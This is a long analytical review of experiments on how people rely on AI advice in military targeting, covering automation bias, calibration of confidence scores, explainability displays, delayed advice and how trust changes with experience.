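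The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures come from a regression on 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong. The regression adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is much less clear that training explains why cadets followed wrong advice less often. If lessons about AI had protected them, one might expect people with more AI background to make fewer of these errors, but in the regression neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being a cadet was the only significant predictor. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

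Cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The regression controls for practice scores, but five practice aircraft measure skill only crudely. The groups also took part three years apart, and the civilians came from nine countries.

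The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the experiment supports, because there were no untrained cadets for comparison. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more careful, telling the outlet that he saw the results as a sign that such training could work and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

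The study does provide good evidence that groups with similar trust in AI can rely on it differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61 and civilians' was 0.59. Cadets were more excited about AI and saw more benefits in it, but also worried more about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, whereas civilians clearly tended to agree. A commander who knew only the average trust scores would have expected the two groups to behave similarly.

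### Refusing advice or keeping one's own answer

Cadets resisted human advice about as much as algorithmic advice, so the 44.4 per cent figure may not show a serious problem with algorithm aversion. Across the experiment they switched 6.5 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm and 6.1 per cent after advice from an analyst, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had rejected advice because it came from a machine, they should have been more willing to take it from a person. Confidence in their own answers is a simpler explanation, and Kahn and colleagues say their measure can't rule it out.

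The figure has another problem. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The total of 516 is so close that it must include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's answer. The study counts advice as followed only when a cadet switches answers, so a cadet who was already right and then received matching advice would count as having refused correct advice.

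A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. Suppose the advice was correct in 260 rounds and the cadets' first answers were right three-quarters of the time, about as often as in practice. They would have been already right in 195 of those rounds and wrong in 65. Since the study recorded 229 refusals, cadets would have switched in about 31 rounds, nearly half of the 65 in which switching would have corrected a mistake.

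Read literally, the West Point figures imply a c of about 0.1, as in the bottom row of the first table, and a total of about 812. The estimate just given puts c at about 0.5 and w at about 0.1, for a total of about 880. The practice rounds had no time limit or hidden features, so the cadets' first answers in the real rounds were probably worse than this estimate assumes, and the true c is probably somewhat lower than 0.5. Even so, the study doesn't show that cadets reject nine out of ten useful corrections.

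The advice was also so poor that it would be unfair to call the cadets stubborn. The researchers made it right about half the time, however they described the adviser. When such an adviser contradicts someone who is right 77 per cent of the time, the adviser is right only 23 per cent of the time. Cadets who ignored every contradiction would have done better than cadets who followed every one. The cadets could not have known this, because they received feedback only during practice.

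The cadets did have a description of the adviser's testing, and they used it. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The description was uninformative in this experiment, since the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. With a real system, however, calibrated trust requires giving more weight to better-tested advice, so the cadets' response may be the most encouraging result in the study.

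### When people can check for themselves

An Australian experiment came closer to a combat task. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a stranger left a cabin and approached the patrol with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainees could fire by clicking a mouse, but were ordered to do so only after positive identification of hostile intent.

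Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software adds, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. In the first series, the object the stranger carried had a large effect. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their figures for the sharper footage imply that trainees decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but about three times in ten when he had a camera. They apparently shot many people who were holding cameras, an error that a correct label might have prevented.

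Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves, partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. That is plausible, but 81 people are too few to show that labels have no effect. In the sharper clips with a gun or a phone, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39, which is consistent with either no effect or a substantial improvement.

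The results were very different when people could not check the machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues used a simulated drone mission that depended on memory. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, and a symbol on each picture marked the people in it as enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

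In the first of two experiments, 135 participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent. They had little confidence in their first answers, and those who changed their answer had been less sure than those who kept it. The robot also told participants that it could make mistakes, so a warning can't fully explain why the Australian trainees ignored their labels.

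These figures are enough to estimate c and w, if first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall. When the robot disagreed with them, participants followed about 72 per cent of its correct answers and about 53 per cent of its wrong ones. They could partly tell good advice from bad, presumably because they faintly remembered the right symbol. They would still have done better to ignore a robot that was answering at random.

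Using those same values in the arithmetic at the start of the section leads to a different conclusion. With the 90 per cent machine, people who behaved like this would get about 887 vehicles right, compared with 812 for someone who rarely follows advice. With the 60 per cent machine, they would get about 717 right, compared with 786. The deference that Holbrook and colleagues call overtrust was excessive because the robot was useless. The same willingness to defer would help with a good machine, so an experiment cannot show how much reliance is too much unless the machine's accuracy is also specified.

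Holbrook and colleagues say they designed the task to create uncertainty and that it doesn't model real targeting procedures. Much real targeting probably falls between their task and the Australian one. For example, an analyst watching footage of a lorry at dusk can replay it, unlike the drone participants, but can't see under the tarpaulin.

### A replica targeting system

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence about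 a target from either an AI system or human analysts.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from a machine. He reports that the gap was especially marked when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He does not give the size of the gap.

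The effect of collateral damage fits with Lushenko's survey, in which civilian deaths reduced officers' trust more than anything else. It needn't mean that people become irrational about machines when lives are at stake, because a small, constant difference in trust can show up only when the expected harm is high. An officer might follow a crude rule and approve a strike if its military value, multiplied by the chance that the target is genuine, exceeds the expected harm to civilians. She thinks that human intelligence is right 90 per cent of the time and machine intelligence 80 per cent. For a target worth 10 units, the expected values are therefore 9 and 8. If the expected harm is 3, she approves the strike on either source. If the harm is 8.5, she approves it only on human intelligence.

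Whether the officer is making a mistake depends on whether the machine really is less accurate. The researchers call the machine's lower approval rate algorithmic aversion, but it shows only that participants preferred one source to another. It would be aversion in the strict sense if the machine's intelligence was at least as good as the human officers' and participants had reason to know it. Similarly, the absence of automation bias means only that participants didn't favour the machine over human officers. They could still have approved too many bad strikes from both.

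Shereshevsky says the gap disappeared when participants saw more of the information behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, explainable features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader commenting on the article below Schneier's post says the second experiment showed three points of source data with each proposed strike. If the first experiment showed none, other differences between the two experiments could have contributed to the change, unless the researchers also randomly assigned participants to see the data or not.

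The gap could also close either because participants approved more strikes or because they approved fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they approved 60 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 50 per cent of those based on machine intelligence. Extra data might raise the second figure to 60 or lower the first to 50. Neither result would show that participants had become better at rejecting bad targets. To test that, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and count how many participants approved them.

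Participants' own traits affected their decisions, as did the source of the intelligence. By the same reader's account, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An armed force that wanted consistent decisions would have to consider who its operators were as well as what information they saw.

### What a survey task can't show about combat

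In the aircraft and drone experiments, people gave an answer before they received any advice. This lets researchers see when advice changes someone's mind, but it may also make people more reluctant to switch, because they have already committed to an answer. An operator whose screen shows a label from the start may never form an independent opinion. The aircraft task also couldn't produce errors of omission, so the West Point figures cover only the other kind of automation bias, errors of commission.

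The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a military force would tolerate in a system it used every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a machine succeed 500 times in a row has a reason to stop checking. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey doesn't have time to develop that habit, so the low rates at West Point may well understate automation bias among experienced operators.

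Participants also know that nobody will die and that researchers are studying them. It is hard to say how this affects the results, since some people may take more care when watched and others may click through a survey carelessly. Another commenter on Schneier's post contrasts the Israeli findings with reports that operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. The findings and the reports don't necessarily conflict, because people can be wary of machines in a survey and still approve a machine's suggestions quickly when a superior expects them to.

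Orders and procedures may matter more than individual psychology. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably did more than automation bias to cause excessive civilian deaths in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about procedures that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeyed one would often follow wrong advice, but the fault would lie with whoever wrote the procedure. Experiments on individuals can't detect this, and Kahn and colleagues suggest testing whole teams.

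The number of strikes depends on how many targets are proposed as well as on the approval rate. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 60 per cent of the human-led targets, they would authorise 60 strikes, but even if they were so wary of the machine that they approved only 10 per cent of its targets, they would authorise about 1,800.

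## What the screen can show, and what it does to trust

Designers can display other information beside a model's label, such as a score, the source of the picture, the part of it that mattered most or a forecast of what will happen next. This information can change people's decisions, as it apparently did in *Black Box Warfare*, where explainable features reduced aversion to the machine's intelligence. But it may do little to help people tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. That depends on what the software calculates and whether the person at the screen can check it.

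### Confidence scores

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often its labels are right, so that, for example, labels scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Training rewards a model for giving high scores to correct labels, but that doesn't ensure its scores will be calibrated on new pictures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites 2017 research that found modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and often wrong when their scores are high.

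Suppose testers check 100 detections marked 90 per cent against what was on the ground and find that 70 were right. At that score the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To calculate the expected calibration error across the whole scale, the testers group all the detections by score, measure the gap between score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If another 300 detections were marked 60 per cent and the gap there was 4 points, the error would be (100 × 20 + 300 × 4) ÷ 400, or 8 points. This average hides the 20-point gap among the high scores, which are the ones commanders act on.

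A commander might judge that hitting a harmless lorry is four times as bad as hitting a real launcher is good, and score them −4 and +1. If p is the chance that the label is right, a strike's expected score is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. She therefore approves strikes on anything marked above 80 per cent, including 100 detections marked 90 per cent. If 90 of those labels are right, the strikes score 90 − 40, or 50. If only 70 are right, she hits 30 harmless lorries instead of the ten she expected, and the score is 70 − 120, or −50. She would then have done better to refuse all 100 strikes, even though her rule was sensible and she followed it.

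A test record would let her change the score she demands without changing her standard. The figures below are invented and continue the same example.

| Score on the screen | Right, out of 100 | Value of 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63 | −85 |
| 90% | 70 | −50 |
| 95% | 76 | −20 |
| 99% | 85 | +25 |

With this model, a displayed score of about 97 per cent corresponds to a real chance of 80 per cent, so her threshold should be 97. Engineers could also correct the scores before she sees them, by dividing the model's raw results by 2.6 before the logistic function converts them into scores. For example, the function converts a raw result of about 2.2 into a score of 0.90. Dividing that result by 2.6 gives 0.85, which the function converts into 0.70. The same division produces the other rows of the table.

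However, the divisor is calculated from test data and is right only in conditions similar to those of the test. The Air Force's overconfident targeting program would have needed a different divisor for its new sensor, and nobody could have calculated it without testing that sensor. Even a perfectly calibrated model may also be of little use. If it gives every vehicle a confidence score of 70 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time, it doesn't help an analyst decide which vehicles to check.

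People can learn to discount an inflated score if they quickly find out when the machine was wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a cloud of coloured dots and an AI's answer about which colour was most common, with a confidence score. The colours were equally common, so the score was the only clue to whether the software would count the answer as correct. Among people who saw overconfident scores, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62 per cent in the first ten of 50 rounds to 19 per cent in the last ten. In another group, higher confidence meant lower accuracy, and 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern. The experiment made learning easy because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Participants also got feedback after every round, whereas an analyst may wait days to learn what was under a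 tarpaulin, or never find out.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether showing a score beside each recommendation helps. In a task where people managed uncrewed vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing the reasons for advice helped people use it correctly, but showing confidence did not. *Transparent systems, opaque results* likewise found no benefit from a valid score that changed from case to case, although telling people about simple features of the algorithm beforehand helped a good deal. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who could see the AI's confidence followed its advice more appropriately, relying on it less when it was wrong.

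Perhaps the difference lies in what people could do about a low score. A low score is useful to an analyst who can ask for another drone pass. If she has only the same dusty picture as the model, and can interpret it no better, a low score leaves her without better information. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which exaggerating a model's confidence improved people's final decisions, presumably because they had been relying too little on good advice. The same exaggeration would serve a commander with a threshold of 80 per cent badly, because it could lift scores over the threshold that should have fallen below it.

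### Where the data came from and how old they are

Showing the source and age of data takes almost no calculation. The software copies the sensor's name and a time stamp from a file, then subtracts the time stamp from the present time. Unlike a confidence score, the result is a fact about the evidence, and an analyst can often check it. The displayed age is misleading when the time stamp records something other than the time of the observation. For example, a database entry edited yesterday may rest on a picture several years old. The 2026 strike at Minab in Iran drew public attention to the danger of stale data.

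Showing several sources can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and an AI's overall verdict. Half also saw separate AI verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was no guide to whether the overall verdict was right.

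Participants treated agreement between the two separate verdicts as confirmation, even though both came from the same language model and could easily share a mistake. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

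A targeting analyst's task differs from a car buyer's, but the analyst looking at the lorry at dusk could make the same mistake if the radio call that seems to confirm the label also prompted the drone flight. A note on the screen that the call prompted the flight would help her more than a tick beside each source.

### Highlighted evidence

Software can also mark the inputs that contributed most to a result. The flooded-building model from earlier, which uses the formula 6 × brownness + 2 × smoothness − 4, gave the dry farmhouse a score of 0.90. Each input's contribution can be calculated relative to an average picture, with brownness and smoothness both at 0.5, for which the formula gives 0. The farmhouse's brownness of 0.9 adds 6 × 0.4, or 2.4, and its smoothness of 0.4 subtracts 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. The score came from the total of 2.2, which is mostly due to brownness, so an accurate display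 would highlight the brown ground.

In a real network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the measured effect changes with the order in which the software adds the inputs. SHAP, a popular method, averages the effect over the possible orders. For pictures, the display is usually a heatmap, which colours the areas that mattered most.

An analyst who sees the ploughed field light up may recognise it as a field and reject the label. But a heatmap shows which pixels were important, not how the model interpreted them, and a highlighted patch of brown ground looks much the same whether it is mud or floodwater. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which one heatmap shows the parts of a dog picture that support the label "Siberian husky" and a nearly identical one shows the parts that support "transverse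 flute". Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the model had relied on the dog's face and was working properly.

### Why a persuasive explanation can be false

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the model's output, but it can be persuasive without being faithful if it fits what the reader already believes. Suppose the display had given "smooth surface, consistent with standing water" as the reason for the farmhouse's score. An experienced analyst might accept this, since it is a good reason to call a building flooded. But it would be false, because the farmhouse's smoothness slightly lowered its score in this model.

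Engineers can test an explanation for faithfulness by changing the inputs it names. If brownness drops to the average of 0.5, the farmhouse's score falls from 0.90 to 0.45, so the explanation based on brownness passes. If smoothness moves to 0.5, the score rises to 0.92, so the explanation based on smoothness fails. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used a larger version of this test on a model that detects cyberattacks on drones. They replaced the highest-ranked input with a realistic value from the training data, then did the same for the top two, and so on up to the top five. They then averaged how far the model's probability for its original answer fell.

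Operators can't run such a test by reading an explanation; they can judge only whether it makes sense. An explanation can also pass the test when the system's reason is bad. "Brown ground" passes even though the house is dry, and a faithful explanation like this helps only someone who can see that the reason is bad.

### "Would change if ..."

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would produce a different label. The farmhouse's label changes when the result falls below zero. With smoothness fixed at 0.4, the display could read "would change to dry if brownness fell from 0.90 to 0.53". Changing smoothness alone could not change the label, because smoothness would have to be −0.7 and the scale stops at 0. Nguyen and colleagues restricted their software to realistic values for this reason, and had it report when it could find no valid change.

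Counterfactual explanations, such as "this would be labelled a lorry if the rail were absent", can expose a weak label. If slightly darker shadows would change the label from launcher to lorry, the analyst should look again. But many different changes may flip a label, and a display that shows only one makes it look decisive. A reader can also mistake a statement about the model for a statement about the scene. The example above sounds as though somebody has established that there is a rail, when the model may have responded to a pole. An enemy who obtained the counterfactuals could also use them to disguise his launchers.

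### Goals, reasons and forecasts

Software that recommends a route or a plan can give different kinds of explanation from software that labels a picture. The best-known military scheme for this comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out three levels of information that an operator needs about an automated partner. The first level covers the machine's goal and proposed action, the second its reasons, and the third its prediction of the outcome and the uncertainty in that prediction. For a supply convoy, the first level might read "reach the bridge by 14:00, using the northern road". The second would add that patrols had reported mines on the southern road, and the third that the convoy should arrive at 13:40, with a one-in-five chance of delay at a ford.

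A planner can check much of this by ringing the patrol or looking up the depth of the ford, which may be why the evidence is better here than for explanations of labels. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), summarising the Army's own research in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that operators consistently performed better as the software became more transparent. Independent summaries are more mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies. In the nine that measured how well operators understood the situation, their understanding either improved or stayed the same. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* cites a meta-analysis of 89 experiments in which transparency reduced errors and saved time overall, but may have increased over-reliance when the model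 was wrong. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, some studies found that people used the advice less accurately, because transparency made them more inclined to agree with it.

The scheme has weak points that the operator may not notice. A designer writes the line stating the goal, but the software may pursue a narrower one, such as the shortest driving time. A forecast also depends on the planner's data. If nobody has patrolled the northern road for a week, the arrival time of 13:40 will look as precise as it would if the road were known to be clear.

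### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it. Mishra and colleagues' experiment with used cars gives some of the clearest recent numbers. Half the participants received written explanations of the verdicts. The researchers combined these explanations with the separate verdicts to make four versions of the screen. The barest and fullest versions compare as follows.

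| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fullest screen made better decisions because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They were no better at spotting its mistakes. Even they would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made them right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations alone had a smaller effect than the separate verdicts. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time, down from 40.0 per cent, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

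The value of the fullest screen depends on how harmful mistakes are. For every 100 recommendations, it led people to accept about seven more correct ones and two more wrong ones. A car buyer would probably accept that trade-off. But suppose the recommendations are for strikes, and the commander considers a wrong one four times as bad as a right one is good. The gain is 7.2 and the loss is 4 × 2.1, or 8.4, so the fullest screen leaves her slightly worse off. Soldiers might not respond as car buyers did, but the example shows why a rise in overall accuracy is not enough to recommend a display for targeting.

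Explanations may fail because they describe the model when users need to know about the case they are judging. Mishra and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who could see how a model reached its answer became less likely to notice large errors, perhaps because studying the model distracted them from the case. But *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2023 finding that explanations improve reliance when they show where and why an AI might fail. An analyst who was told that a model confuses ploughed fields with floodwater could use that warning for every farmhouse she assessed, whereas a heatmap of one farmhouse would help only if she worked out the weakness herself.

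### Judging first, and advice that arrives late

A designer can hold back the machine's answer instead of adding information. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Researchers call the second kind cognitive forcing. The software might hide its label until the analyst has typed what they see, such as "lorry, load covered, no launcher visible", or show the label only after a few seconds. According to Mishra and colleagues, cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance but demanded more effort.

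Requiring an analyst to record her own judgment before she sees the AI's label also helps her commander. If she wrote "launcher" before seeing the label, her agreement is independent evidence that the commander can give weight to, whereas if she saw the label first, she may only be repeating it. The requirement also has drawbacks. People may cling to a bad first answer, and they may come to fill in a compulsory text box as automatically as they press P to proceed.

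*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and finally its explanation. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76 per cent of the time, so they left much of its value unused. Their confidence rose along the way, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence doesn't seem to help much either. In *Engaging with AI*, it barely changed how well participants used the advice.

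*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on delayed AI advice, funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Seventeen people in virtual reality looked down from a drone over a darkened landscape. As each object came into view, a targeting reticle appeared over it, and its colour showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for anything else. Participants had about two and a half seconds to press a button. In some blocks the colour appeared at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. In others it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90 per cent of the time.

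When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2 per cent of the time with instant advice and 61.1 per cent with delayed advice. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own view first. The delayed advice was also more accurate, so the study can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy. But people normally follow a more accurate aid more, even when it is wrong, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain why participants were better at resisting the delayed advice. Some may have pressed the button before the colour appeared. Participants had an AI in every block, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done without one.

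The team results deserve less weight than their precision suggests. The researchers combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight, which were right 74 per cent of the time when the AI's wrong advice came instantly and 100 per cent of the time when it was delayed. The more than 11 million simulated decisions they report all reuse the answers of the same 17 people. The slower AI was wrong in only about 15 of each person's 150 trials, and recombining the answers adds no new situations. A short delay is easy for an armed force to test where a second doesn't matter, but it would be a poor idea for a crew facing an incoming missile.

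### When the explanation is a conversation

A chat interface changes how people receive an explanation, even when the evidence behind it stays the same. Fluent prose is usually a sign that a human writer understands the subject, but a language model writes fluently whether its answer is right or wrong, so readers lose a cue they have long relied on.

Nguyen and colleagues isolated this effect fairly well. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was right about 14 and wrong about six. The researchers included high and low confidence scores among both the right and the wrong verdicts, so that participants couldn't simply follow the score. A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard with highlighted inputs, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes. The rest could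 ask a chatbot, which used the same methods as the dashboard and put the results into prose.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgment when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decision correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90) and trusted the two about equally. But when the software contradicted a correct first judgment, chatbot users almost always deferred to it.

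Both interfaces look less harmful in the other two rows. If each decision was simply to accept or reject a verdict, the averages imply that people without explanations accepted 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. Dashboard users accepted 13 and 4.2, and chatbot users 13 and 4.8. By this calculation, the dashboard helped people recognise good verdicts without leading them to accept more bad ones, and the chatbot did slightly worse. The figures for keeping a correct judgment are probably less stable, because they cover only alerts that the person had first judged correctly, and at most six of those per person. But the chatbot did worse than the dashboard in both calculations, so neither gives a reason to prefer it for checking alerts.

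Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative hides uncertainty that raw readings leave visible. A chat interface could keep the sensor data on screen beside the text, or prompt analysts to enter their own interpretation before it shows a response. Soldiers under fire might behave differently from volunteers auditing past incidents at a desk, but there is no obvious reason they would check more.

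### Does trust require opening the black box?

Military funding did much to create the field of explainable AI. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to develop models that were easier to explain without losing accuracy, and to help people understand and appropriately trust them. People still disagree about how much such explanations matter to the soldiers who use the systems.

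Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, argue that armed forces need to know what happens inside the systems they buy. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. They complain that companies with the resources to build advanced systems either don't make them transparent or keep their methods secret to protect a commercial advantage. They propose letting firms keep products closed to the general market but open to trusted government auditors under contract, and training enough military specialists to understand what the auditors find.

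The black box that Lindelauf and Meerveld want to open is closed partly for legal reasons. Access would give an armed force the training data, the designers' assumptions and the test results, all of which it can use, but would not make the model's weights understandable. Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that explanations of object detection depend heavily on the model and the setting, and often get worse when the data change. When that happens, an operator loses a reliable explanation in the unfamiliar conditions where she most wants one.

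Wood's 2024 paper in effect argues that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible use. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. If someone is supervising, an explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the subtle factors behind the output, and a full one will take too long to read. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a box to tick and assign a system to people who have general training but don't know its quirks. He grants that explanations help engineers design systems and investigate their failures.

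In his view, operators need to be able to predict the system, and they learn to do this through familiarity. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and knows which one means that Buddy has found food. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better in general but would predict Buddy less well. He wants the handlers of military AI to know their systems as he knows Buddy.

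The analogy with dogs is weakest on stability and feedback. An update can change how a model behaves overnight without changing its screen, whereas Buddy's behaviour doesn't change that suddenly. Wood also sees at once whether Buddy has found food, while an analyst may never learn what was in the lorry. Familiarity requires a stable system and good feedback, and a force that can't provide them will need the auditors and records that Lindelauf and Meerveld ask for.

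The recent experiments mostly support Wood on explanations of single outputs. Such explanations tend to make people agree with the system more, without making them better at catching its errors. But the experiments don't support removing everything from the screen except the label. The Army's work on vehicles suggests that people can use reasons and forecasts they can check. A warning about where a model fails could also give a new handler some of what a dog owner learns over years.

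The American firm Charles River Analytics is developing RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), which aims at that kind of knowledge. It explains software that has learned tactics by trial and error, and adjusts the explanation to suit a specialist or a general user. In an interview reported in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), Jeff Druce, a senior scientist at the firm, describes how his team tested it. They built AI agents that did well in some situations and badly in others, then tested whether explanations helped people tell those situations apart. Druce says that people with explanations understood the agents more accurately, deployed them more effectively and trusted them more, and that all three results were statistically significant.

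The second result matters most because an officer would have to decide whether to use the system in a given situation. The third is not a benefit in itself, since some of the agents' work was bad and deserved distrust. JED doesn't report sample sizes or how large the improvements were, and the claims come from the developer. A more convincing trial would count how often people with and without explanations sent an agent into a situation it couldn't handle.

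## How training and experience change trust

An operator also learns about a model by seeing what happens when she follows its advice. Wood expects this experience to be more useful to her than explanations. How well her trust comes to match the model's performance depends on how often she sees the results and how heavily she weighs the failures.

### A rule for updating trust

A simple rule describes how trust could change with use:

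new trust = old trust + rate × (outcome − old trust)

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The rate determines how much each outcome changes the operator's trust, from 0, where her trust never changes, to 1, where it always equals the latest outcome. A higher rate after failures makes them count for more than successes. The table uses invented rates of 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, for an operator who starts at 0.50 and sees ten outcomes.

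| After outcome | Error on 2nd only | Error on 9th only | Errors on 2nd and 9th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The systems in the first two columns have the same record, nine right out of ten, but she ends up trusting one at 0.74 and the other at 0.59. The late error lowers her final trust more because she had more trust to lose and has had less time to regain it. She would need about seven successes in a row after that error to get back to 0.78.

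Over time, her trust settles around the level where expected gains and losses are equal. For a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, that level is 0.75, the solution to 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − trust) = 0.1 × 0.3 × trust. If successes and failures carried equal weight, it would be 0.90. The extra weight on failures therefore makes her trust a good system too little, however long she uses it.

Errors in war do more harm than successes do good, and the commander in the earlier example allowed for this when she required an 80 per cent chance that a label was right. If, out of prudence, she also gives errors extra weight when she estimates the system's reliability, she counts the harm twice and rejects a system that meets her own standard.

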